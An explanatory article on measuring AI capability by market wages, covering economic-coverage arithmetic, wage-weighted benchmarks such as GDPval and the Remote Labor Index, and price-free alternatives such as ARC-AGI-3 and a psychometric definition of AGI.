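# Market wages as a measure of AI capability

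## How wages are used to measure AI

Researchers and AI companies often measure artificial intelligence by the paid work it can do. They collect tasks that people do for a living, record or estimate what people earn for them, and report how much of that work a system can do, either in dollars or as a percentage. The percentage is usually economic coverage, which is the share of work, weighted by pay, that an AI system can do or does.

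Suppose an AI can do work for which people earn half of all wages. That share partly reflects the AI's capability, or how close it is to doing everything people do for money. It also reflects the labour market, in which an hour of one person's work sells for several times as much as an hour of another's. Most of the disagreement about wage-based measures is about how far anyone can separate the two.

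### From the employment test to priced tasks

The best-known version of the idea is OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the long-standing goal of a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets this definition depends heavily on how "most" is measured, and the charter doesn't specify whether to count jobs, tasks, hours or pay.

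Before OpenAI existed, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 2005 that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do. That fraction doesn't account for what the jobs pay. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, points out that Nilsson softened the test. He began by requiring programs to perform the jobs and ended by requiring only the capability to automate them, in part because many present jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. MIRI also sketched a version of the test that uses a fixed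 list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each.

Later definitions of AGI were more directly economic. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists two, $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in world GDP. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the charter's wording an "economic redefinition" of a term that used to concern flexible and resourceful thinking, and remarks that the iPhone met the profit standard long ago. The profit figure came from press reports about a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a commentator's newsletter from September 2026, the two companies rewrote that contract in April 2026 so that the payments no longer depend on technical progress, but the charter's wording has not changed.

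The charter came without a test. Researchers have since built several that bear on it, and these put dollar figures on the tasks.

### Three uses of wages

Test designers can use wages to choose the tasks, to put a value on each task, and to combine the results into one score. A test may use wages for only one of these purposes.

Wages can also determine which tasks a test includes. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in nine big sectors of the US economy. The headline score gives no extra weight to expensive tasks, but pay still affects the result. Occupations with few workers and low pay are left out, so the test doesn't show whether AI could do their work. *JobBench* (2026) criticizes this way of choosing tasks for telling "a replacement story". Its own tasks draw on a survey in which more than 1,500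 workers reported which of their duties they would prefer AI to take over. Economics still plays some part in the selection, because the 35 occupations are ones where both the wish to delegate and the economic exposure are high.

Researchers usually value a task by multiplying the hours it takes by an hourly wage. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents in production settings, also multiplies by a factor for benefits such as health care and retirement contributions. The factor is 1.3 in the United States, so a three-hour task in an occupation that pays $40 an hour is valued at $156. A language model first estimates the hours, and experts in the field then adjust the estimate.

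The product stands in for the task price, which is what a buyer pays to have one unit of a task done by a person or a machine. Some researchers estimate the price directly. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, assembled 100 office tasks at the Chinese company Baidu. Practitioners who knew what similar jobs had cost on outsourcing platforms provided prices for about a fifth of the tasks. For the rest, the researchers averaged three experts' estimates after discarding clear outliers. The average task costs $6.86 and takes a junior worker 2.32 hours, or about $3 an hour. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, the same task would cost about $17.

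The same test shows the effect of weighting the final score by price. Zhou and colleagues used three methods to score five language models and the best human attempt at each task.

| | Every task equal | Weighted by human hours | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | 30.13 | 93.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | 34.73 | 106.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | 31.29 | 95.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | 27.14 | 79.33 |
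| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | 30.81 | 76.97 |
| Best human attempt | 27.79 | 54.45 | 144.61 |

The columns use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. (The human scores are low partly because a file that fails any basic usability check scores zero.) When every task counts the same, GLM-5.2 leads by 0.4 points, which is close to a tie on 100 tasks. When tasks are weighted by price, Qwen3.7-Plus scores 14% higher than GLM-5.2, which drops to third. MiniMax M3 is last when tasks are unweighted, third when they are weighted by hours, and last again when they are weighted by price. The models and their answers are the same in every column, so a ranking of systems can depend on the weights, and weighting by time cannot replace weighting by price.

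Other tests also include monetary figures in their results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports both the share of freelance projects that an AI completes and the cost of having humans do those projects. According to *JobBench*, *$OneMillion-Bench* prices 400 expert tasks by multiplying the hours they take a senior expert by the market wage, and an agent's score is the share of that priced work it can reliably deliver.

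*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, calculates the dollar value of each output by multiplying the time an expert takes to complete it by the median hourly wage of the occupation. It takes its weights from each sector's share of GDP, because weights based on wages would count wages twice and give high-wage occupations additional influence.

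### Capability, diffusion, permission and the Baumol effect

Capability is what a system can do to an acceptable standard when given a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that task. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that a definition of AGI should rest on capability alone. They accept economic value as a possible measure, but worry that it would require a system to be deployed before its value counts.

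Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, can lag far behind capability. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy. A survey of which firms use AI therefore measures something different from a test of what AI can do.

Institutional permission is whether laws, licences, liability rules, employers and developers allow a machine to do a task. Even if an AI can draft a prescription as well as a doctor, the law may allow only doctors to issue one. Morris and colleagues note that a system able to do economically important tasks can still yield no economic value for legal, ethical or social reasons.

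The Baumol effect is the rise in pay and prices in fields where productivity is not growing. It happens because employers in those fields have to compete for workers with employers in fields where productivity is growing. William Baumol and William Bowen described it in the 1960s using the example of musicians. A Schubert quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in the nineteenth century, yet musicians now earn far more. Hourly pay for a task can therefore rise even though the task has not changed.

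### The coverage formula

The arithmetic of economic coverage is short:

coverage = sum of (a × wage × hours) / sum of (wage × hours)

For each task, a is 1 if the AI can do it and 0 if it cannot. The denominator is the wage bill, which is hours worked on a task or in an occupation multiplied by hourly pay, summed over workers. The numerator is the part of the wage bill that goes to tasks the AI can do. A researcher could instead set a to 1 for tasks where people already use AI, and the formula would then measure diffusion.

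Take an invented economy with three tasks.

| Task | Hours | Hourly pay | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 40 | $25 | $1,000 |
| Contract drafting | 20 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Care work | 40 | $25 | $1,000 |
| Total | 100 | | $4,000 |

An AI that can only draft contracts covers one of the three tasks (33%), 20 of the 100 hours (20%), and $2,000 of the $4,000 in pay (50%).

A second hypothetical AI can keep the books and do the care work but cannot draft a contract. It covers 67% of the tasks, 80% of the hours and, like the first, 50% of the pay. The two systems therefore have identical economic coverage, though they have no task in common. In the charter's terms, the second AI can do "most" of the work when work is measured by number of tasks or by hours, but not when it is measured by pay.

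One can see why by rewriting the formula:

coverage = share of hours covered × (average wage of covered work / average wage of all work)

The average wage in this economy is $40 an hour. Pay-weighted coverage is 20% × (100/40) for the contract drafter and 80% × (25/40) for the other system, so both come to 50%. Weighting by pay raises the figure for systems whose tasks pay above the average and lowers it for those whose tasks pay below it, and readers cannot tell from the coverage figure alone which has happened.

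Studies seldom have scores of exactly 0 or 1 to put into the formula. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), which covers the UK Civil Service, gives each duty in a job advert a fractional score for its exposure to AI. One sample vacancy has an average score of 0.444 and represents a paybill of about £69,200. Multiplying the two gives an "AI opportunity" of about £30,700. An average of 0.444 could come from a system that does 44% of the duties outright, or from one that does part of every duty and finishes none. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, whereas scores of only 0 and 1 with the same average would give about 0.5, so this vacancy is much closer to the second case. The £30,700 figure therefore doesn't show whether someone still has to be there to finish each duty.

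The study also assumes the hours in that calculation. Adverts tend to list duties roughly in order of importance, so the study gives each duty three quarters of the weight of the one above it. The average exposure would be 0.433 if all duties had equal weight, and 0.493 if each had half the weight of the one above. On the same paybill, those figures give roughly £30,000 and £34,000. That difference is tolerable for a single post, but it would add up to a large sum across a whole civil service if the errors were all in the same direction.

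Researchers must also decide whose wages to include in the denominator. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Many tests also leave out physical work. Excluding care work from the invented economy for this reason reduces the wage bill to $3,000 and raises the contract drafter's coverage from 50% to 67%, with no change in what the drafter can do. Half of all wages can be very different from half the wages in office jobs, so readers need to know which one the researchers mean.

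Critics raise two objections to measuring AI by wages, and both apply however carefully the calculations are done. First, a task may pay well for reasons other than its difficulty. Second, automation changes wages, so the wage used to weight a task may no longer hold once machines can do it.

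## The case for measuring AI by the pay its tasks command

Both objections are about how to weight tasks, and any test score given as a single number requires some weighting. Giving every task equal weight is also a choice, and usually a less considered one. A defender of wages can therefore admit that pay is a flawed guide to difficulty and still claim that it works better than the alternatives for measuring how much of the economy's work a system can do.

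### A common unit for unlike tasks

The share of tasks an AI system can do depends on how finely the test's designer happens to divide the work. Suppose a system can draft a contract and animate a cartoon but cannot close a company's accounts. It does two tasks out of three, or 67%. If the designer splits closing the accounts into ten steps and scores each one, the same system does two tasks out of twelve, or 17%, though its abilities haven't changed.

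Weighting tasks by price avoids this problem. If the contract costs $300, the animation $500 and the accounts $200, a system that can do everything but the accounts does 80% of the work by value. Splitting the accounts into ten steps doesn't change that share, because the steps together still cost $200. Weighting by price also makes a test harder to pad. If a system can do none of a test's ten $1,000 projects, adding ninety $5 chores that it can do raises its score from 0 to 90% by count, but only to 4% by value.

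Hours of human work can be added up just as pay can, so the case for pay needs an advantage that hours lack. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, compares two tests. The average project in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which is built from freelance work, takes a person 29 hours. The average task in APEX-Agents, which is drawn from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, takes two. The freelance project takes more than fourteen times as long, but clients paid about $600 for it on average, and two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than that.

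A company deciding what to automate would care about the $600, and so would a government estimating how much of its citizens' income AI could affect. A measure that treats the freelance project as fourteen times the legal task gives both of them the wrong answer. This argument doesn't depend on whether the lawyer's hours are also more difficult.

### What buyers give up

Pay is also evidence of what people want. A client who pays $200 for a logo would rather have the logo than anything else $200 could buy. The logo is worth at least $200 to the client, who might have paid $2,000 if no cheaper designer had been available, so pay can greatly understate the value of work. Still, it shows that somebody wanted the work enough to give something up for it, which is evidence that logic puzzles and exam questions lack.

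A client usually pays for a finished job and has little use for part of an animation, so a test that follows the market should give no money for partial work. This rule can lower scores considerably. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test of long professional tasks led from the University of California, Berkeley, reports scores both with and without partial credit. On the easiest of its three tiers, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 earned 64.7% of the available marks but fully completed only 38.1% of the tasks. On the hardest tier, it earned 11.2% of the marks and completed no tasks.

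Weights based on wages also have the advantage of coming from outside the AI industry. OpenAI built GDPval and sells some of the models that the test ranks, so a reader might reasonably worry about weights the company made up itself. OpenAI does not control what accountants earn, but it still chooses which of their tasks go into the test, and outside wage data do not protect against a slanted selection.

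The argument from buyers is weaker for salaried work. An employer pays an accountant a monthly salary for a bundle of duties and never sets a price for a single reconciliation. Dividing the salary by the hours worked gives an average across those duties, which may include some tasks the employer would pay a lot for and others it would drop. Freelance work avoids this problem because the client buys one project at one price, but freelancers do only some kinds of work, and salaried work makes up far more of the economy.

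### Correcting the tilt towards coding

When people who build tests for AI agents are free to choose the tasks, they mostly choose programming. The best evidence comes from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), which compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market.

The researchers started from O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each of 1,016 occupations. For each area of work, they multiplied the number of people employed by the median salary to get total pay. They then sampled 10,288 of the benchmark tasks, drawing more from each benchmark until new tasks stopped adding new kinds of work, and had GPT-5 match each task to the occupations and activities it resembled. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches. Agreement was about 90%, which is high enough to trust large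 differences but perhaps not small ones.

Benchmark tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field that has 7.6% of US employment by the study's count. Three other fields hardly appear in the benchmarks, although their work is mostly digital, so today's agents could at least attempt it.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
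| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column shows shares of 19,179 examples, so all legal work accounts for roughly sixty of them. The 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the areas of work in the study's classification, which is consistent with 13 of 23 job families. Two skills, getting information and working with computers, dominate the benchmarks but account for less than 5% of employment. Dealing with other people, which most jobs require, is largely missing from them.

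Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Programming tasks are easy to describe in words and easy to check automatically, unlike negotiations or management decisions. An average score across such tests therefore mostly measures performance on the work that was easiest to grade. Sampling tasks by pay forces test builders to include well-paid work such as management, which the study identifies as both economically valuable and neglected.

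The size of the tilt is uncertain for two reasons. First, the study counts test items, which is only a rough guide to where effort goes, because developers give little attention to some benchmarks with many items. Second, an agent that writes good code can also use it outside the software industry, for example to build a financial model or clean up a hospital's records, so 7.6% of employment probably understates how much work coding skill can help with. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that general programming tests still miss much of what is specific to other fields.

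Pay may not be needed to make the correction, since a headcount of workers would also show that coding has too large a place. A headcount would correct the tilt more strongly, because programmers earn more than the average worker and so have a larger share of total pay than of jobs. Pay and headcount also disagree about low-paid work. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks neglect both management and personal care and service. Weighting by pay would help with management, but it would give personal care less weight than a headcount would. The argument from sampling therefore supports using labour-market data of some kind, but the case for preferring pay to headcount relies on the argument about what buyers give up.

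### Where pay enters GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They considered only occupations that people carry out mainly on computers. GPT-4o labelled each task in an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. They then took the five qualifying occupations in each sector with the largest total pay. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

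Total pay depends on headcount as well as salaries, so this rule favors highly paid occupations less than it may seem to. Two million clerks earning $40,000 each have a total wage bill of $80 billion, while 100,000 specialists earning $300,000 each have one of $30 billion, so the clerks would be selected first. The cut-offs produce some odd results. An occupation in a sector that accounts for 4.9% of GDP is excluded however much its workers earn, and the sixth-largest occupation in a huge sector is excluded even if its wage bill is bigger than that of the fifth-largest in a small sector.

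Experienced professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each task in the usual way, multiplying experts' estimates of the time it takes by the occupation's median wage. The average task takes seven hours. Every hour of work within an occupation is therefore valued equally, so a lawyer's routine letter and most delicate brief differ in value only if one takes longer. The result is an estimate of labour cost, not a price that a client has paid.

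The headline score is the share of blind comparisons in which professionals in the relevant field rate a model's work as better than or as good as a human expert's. The published results come from the openly released set, which has five tasks for each occupation, so every occupation has equal weight, whatever its wage bill.

Suppose a model matches experts on 40% of the tasks in an occupation with a wage bill of $300 billion, and on 80% of those in an occupation with a wage bill of $30 billion. The plain average is 60%, but the average weighted by pay is 44%. GDPval's win rate is therefore not a measure of economic coverage. Weighting each occupation's result by its wage bill could bring it closer to one, and Patwardhan and colleagues had already calculated total wages for 831 occupations to choose which ones to include.

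### Prices from freelance work

SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance software engineering, values each task at what the job paid, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a later benchmark of professional work. These prices are better than GDPval's because they belong to particular jobs rather than to a whole occupation. However, SWE-Lancer's tasks cover only 8.7% of the areas of work in the study by Wang and colleagues, while GDPval's 220 open tasks cover 47.8%.

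RLI is meant to have both. Mazeika and colleagues asked freelancers on the platform Upwork for projects they had already completed, along with the client's brief, the input files, the finished work, and the time and cost of producing it. They added a smaller number of projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240. These range from game development to architecture, represent more than 6,000 hours of work, and fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They left out physical work, such as local photography, and work that evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Convenience therefore affected the choice of projects in this test too, although here it worked against coding and favoured design, video and audio.

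RLI has two main ways of scoring an agent against these projects. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. "Dollars earned" adds up what the freelancers' versions of those same projects cost. An agent that completed everything would earn $143,991. (Mazeika and colleagues also report a cost index, called autoflation, which tracks how much AI reduces the cost of the whole bundle.)

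The ranking of the systems can depend on the measure, as it can with the office tasks from Baidu. The table gives two of the launch results from October 2025, and its last three rows are calculated from the others.

| | Grok 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Dollars earned | $858 | $1,180 |
| Projects completed (approximate) | 5 | 4 |
| Share of the $143,991 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
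| Average value of a completed project | $172 | $295 |

GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned 38% more. If the two systems cost the same to run, a client who wanted as many jobs done as possible would have preferred Grok 4, and one who wanted to save money on freelancers would have preferred GPT-5. The table also shows that both systems succeeded mainly on low-paying projects, which the automation rate alone would not reveal. The average project in the test is worth about $600, and the systems' share of the money was less than half their share of the projects.

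The ranking itself is weak evidence because it depends on four projects against five. Weighting by price makes this problem worse, because prices are so uneven. The median project cost $200, the mean was more than three times that, and the most expensive cost over $10,000. One $10,000 project makes up about 7% of all the money in the test, as much as fifty median projects. An agent that completed only that project would have earned several times as much as either GPT-5 or Grok 4. A test weighted by pay therefore needs many more tasks than an unweighted one to be equally reliable, especially expensive ones, which are the slowest to collect and grade.

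The launch scores probably also understate what the models of the time could do. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the original evaluation had at most one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. Some projects call for Photoshop files or 3D models, and popular programs for making these don't run on the Linux desktop given to some agents. The evaluators later extended the time limit and installed more software.

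### The scores in 2026

In their February 2026 review, Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score, 74%, winning 60% of its comparisons with human experts and tying another 14%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when GDPval launched, had won or tied 47.6%. On RLI, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the top score from 2.5% to 4%.

GDPval and RLI both consist of work with a dollar value attached, but the top score on GDPval is more than eighteen times the top score on RLI. This is partly because GDPval is mostly research and writing, at which language models are strong, while RLI is mostly multimedia, at which they were much weaker. RLI projects also take about four times as long, and they come from real commissions, whereas experts devised the GDPval tasks for the test. A claim that AI can do a certain share of "economically valuable" tasks therefore means little without knowing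 which tasks were tested. Pricing each task allows researchers to add up results within a test, but it doesn't make the sample of tasks representative.

High scores also wouldn't mean that AI could earn what the workers are paid. GDPval and RLI give an agent everything it needs at the outset, and neither involves the usual back-and-forth with a client or manager. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models that score highly on these tests to change how people do their jobs, with more time spent delegating and checking, rather than replace them outright.

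### Research and new kinds of work

Pay is most informative when the buyer gets most of the benefit and can judge the work when it arrives. Much professional work meets both conditions. A company that pays for a tax return or a set of engineering drawings soon finds out whether they are any good, and it gets most of the benefit if they are.

Pay can be a poor measure of the value of research. A university pays a biologist the same salary in the year of a failed experiment as in the year of a discovery. Once the discovery is published, others can use it without paying, so most of its value never reaches the biologist or the university. Multiplying hours by wages would give a proof that opens up a new field the same value as an equally laborious one that nobody reads. A measure based on pay may be reasonable for accountancy but badly mismeasure science, where it might barely count a system's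 most important achievements.

Wage statistics also miss new kinds of work, because they cover only occupations that a government has already classified. To choose the fields for Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues started from the 2018 US occupational classification and grouped occupations that use similar software. They explicitly declined to select industries by economic ranking. This gave them 51 fields, to which they added four for digital work that appears in current research and practice but not yet in the classification. Official wage data would have had no figures for these four.

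Sun and colleagues count 55 fields in their test and say that GDPval covers only 16 of them. The comparison favours Agents' Last Exam, since its builders drew up the list, but it shows that a test can be broad without using pay to choose its fields. By not using pay, however, they give up any outside guide to how much each field should count. Their main score is the share of tasks that an agent fully completes, with every task counted equally, so a field's weight depends on how many tasks it has. Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the test, publishes a leaderboard in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Of the 122 public tasks there, 26 are in the physical and life sciences, 19 are in business and finance, and two are in law. That gives science far more weight than its share of US wages would. This weighting may be better for studying AI's effect on research, but it distorts a measure of AI's effect on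 incomes, and two legal tasks are too few to support any conclusion about lawyers.

Scores on the test have risen quickly. The best agent completed 24% of the public tasks in the results that Sun and colleagues published in June 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the later leaderboard with 45.9%, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. Either figure would be hard to translate into a share of the wage bill, and the test's backers don't claim that anyone can. Snorkel AI's launch announcement, *Agents’ Last Exam*, describes the test as one that "tracks capability, not economic outcomes".

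## The case for leaving prices out of the measure

Some researchers object on principle to using pay in a test of AI. They see intelligence as a property of the system and wages as a property of the labour market, so they think a change in the market should not change a measurement of the system. Two groups have designed scores based on this view, one for how efficiently a system learns and the other for how many human mental abilities it has.

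### Scoring how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, builds tests on this idea. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The foundation considers automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence".

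Chollet defines a system's intelligence by its skill relative to what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. A developer with enough data can make a system skilled at a task by training it on that task. Suppose one system prepares good tax returns after seeing a million examples and another does so after seeing ten. A client would pay the same for either return, so a measure based on pay would give both systems the same score. By Chollet's definition, the second is far more intelligent, and it would probably learn the next job sooner.

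The foundation's latest test, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of short turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first sight. An AI's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs:

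level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. If that figure is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the last of five levels makes up a third of a game's score. The final score is the average over all games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup. It reached 99.9% in a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and there it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may one day date AGI's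 creation to around this model. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

"Efficiency" here covers only actions in the game, so reasoning longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted. Astra may match people in how much experience it needs, but this doesn't show that it matches them in the money or energy it uses.

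### Scoring human mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of research on test scores. The test has ten domains, each worth ten points and divided into narrower parts. In mathematics, for example, a system can earn two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

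| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its scores from the same table. The 57% score therefore describes a model more than a year old. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but different graders could reach different totals.

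Psychologists settled on the domains before anyone argued about AGI, so a developer can't quietly drop the ones its model fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging definitions of AGI, rates the test highly for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI and "not economy-level AI". They repeat their co-author Marcus's point about the iPhone and don't offer the score as a forecast of automation.

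### The invariance argument

The objection to wages has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system's capability has not changed, a measure of its capability should not change either.
2. Wages can change while the system stays the same, and pay-weighted coverage changes with them.
3. Therefore, pay-weighted coverage does not measure capability.

In the invented economy of bookkeeping, contract drafting and care work, one AI could only draft contracts, the other could do everything else, and each covered 50% of the $4,000 wage bill. If a reform let many more people practise law, and pay for contract drafting fell from $100 an hour to $50 while hours stayed the same, the wage bill would fall to $3,000. The contract drafter's coverage would drop to 33%, and the other system's would rise to 67%. If AGI means being able to do more than half of all work by pay, the second system would become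 AGI because of the reform, even though its abilities had not changed.

The second premise is arithmetic, so a defender of wages would have to dispute the first. They might point out that many respectable measures are comparisons. A student's rank in an exam can fall because the other students improved, and an AI that matches a well-educated adult today might not match one in a century. But a fall in lawyers' pay doesn't change what lawyers can do, so it doesn't change the AI's capability relative to people either.

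The argument therefore succeeds against using current wages to measure capability. It doesn't rule out using wages fixed at one year's level, since those would not change. Nor does it show that every steady measure is good. For example, weighting tasks by the number of letters in their names would produce a useless score, even though changes in the market would not affect it.

The argument fails if the goal is to measure economic importance. The tasks the contract drafter can do were worth $2,000 in pay before the reform and are worth $1,000 after it. A government estimating how much income AI could affect now needs the lower figure. Current wages are a good measure of the income at stake because they reflect such changes, though this also makes them a bad measure of capability. OpenAI's charter invites confusion because it combines capability with economic importance, defining a kind of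 system by the economic value of the work it can do.

### How steady price-free scores are

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can also change while the model stays the same. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings switched on. One retains the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condenses a long history so the model can keep working from it. Sol completed all six levels of one game with these settings, while no leading model had got past its first level in the official setup.

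This objection is weaker than the one about lawyers' pay. A model that can keep its earlier reasoning is arguably a different system from one that can't, so the score changes because the system has changed. Still, "Astra scores 62.7%" and "Astra scores 99.9%" are both true, and neither is much use without a description of the setup.

Developers can raise a model's score on a price-free test too, by training it on many similar puzzles. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for an earlier ARC test in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code. This suggests that the model's training data contained many such puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps most of the games private and makes them differ from the public ones, so raising a score this way is harder but probably not impossible.

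The foundation also replaces its tests as AI improves. ARC Prize (2025) says AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap between people and AI "definitionally a moving target". Critics make a similar objection to measuring AI by economically valuable work, because what counts as economically valuable may change as machines take over the work. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed fixed, but a score of 60% on one ARC test doesn't mean the same as 60% on the next.

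The same model can score very differently on ARC-AGI-3 and on tests of professional work. On *JobBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 42.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Some of the gap may exist because the agents in JobBench could use tools and files. The gap also fits Chollet's distinction between skill and learning, because models are trained on far more reports and spreadsheets than unfamiliar games without instructions. An employer who judged Opus 4.7's usefulness by its ARC-AGI-3 score would have badly underestimated it.

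### Weights without prices

A measure that leaves out prices still needs weights. The ARC-AGI-3 formula squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% instead of 50%. The foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human performance more clearly from wasteful play. That is sensible, but Chollet's definition doesn't require it.

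The choice of weights matters more in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, who acknowledge that equal weights are one of many possible schemes. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system with 90% on speed earns nine points towards general intelligence even if it can't store any new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a high total can hide such a failure and recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total.

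*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average of the same domain scores with a measure that penalizes imbalance. The geometric mean, an extreme example, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the overall score zero. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its overall score would fall from 57% to 0% with no change in its answers.

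The total also depends on how finely the test divides the mind, just as a count of tasks depends on how finely a designer divides the work. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, another co-author, has published a list of broad abilities that counts long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If the test did the same and gave the resulting nine domains equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement. A system with every mental ability and no control of a body would score 50% on this measure and 100% on that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Research on human test scores supports the claim that hearing and mathematics are distinct abilities, but it doesn't show that they deserve equal weight in a definition of AGI.

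An equally weighted score also shows little about which work is affected. Two systems could each score 90%, one unable to process sound and the other unable to do mathematics. The first couldn't answer telephones at a call centre, and the second couldn't do much accounting. That difference would matter to a company or a government, but the total is the same for both systems. Weighting coverage by pay would at least put a figure on the difference, though the full list of domain scores would help too.

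### Weights from welfare and workers' wishes

Some researchers want weights that reflect the value of work without taking that value from the market. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, start from the fact that AI companies train their models to do well on benchmarks. The weights in a benchmark therefore influence what the companies improve next. For a test with a single item, the best weight in their model is:

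weight = welfare value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

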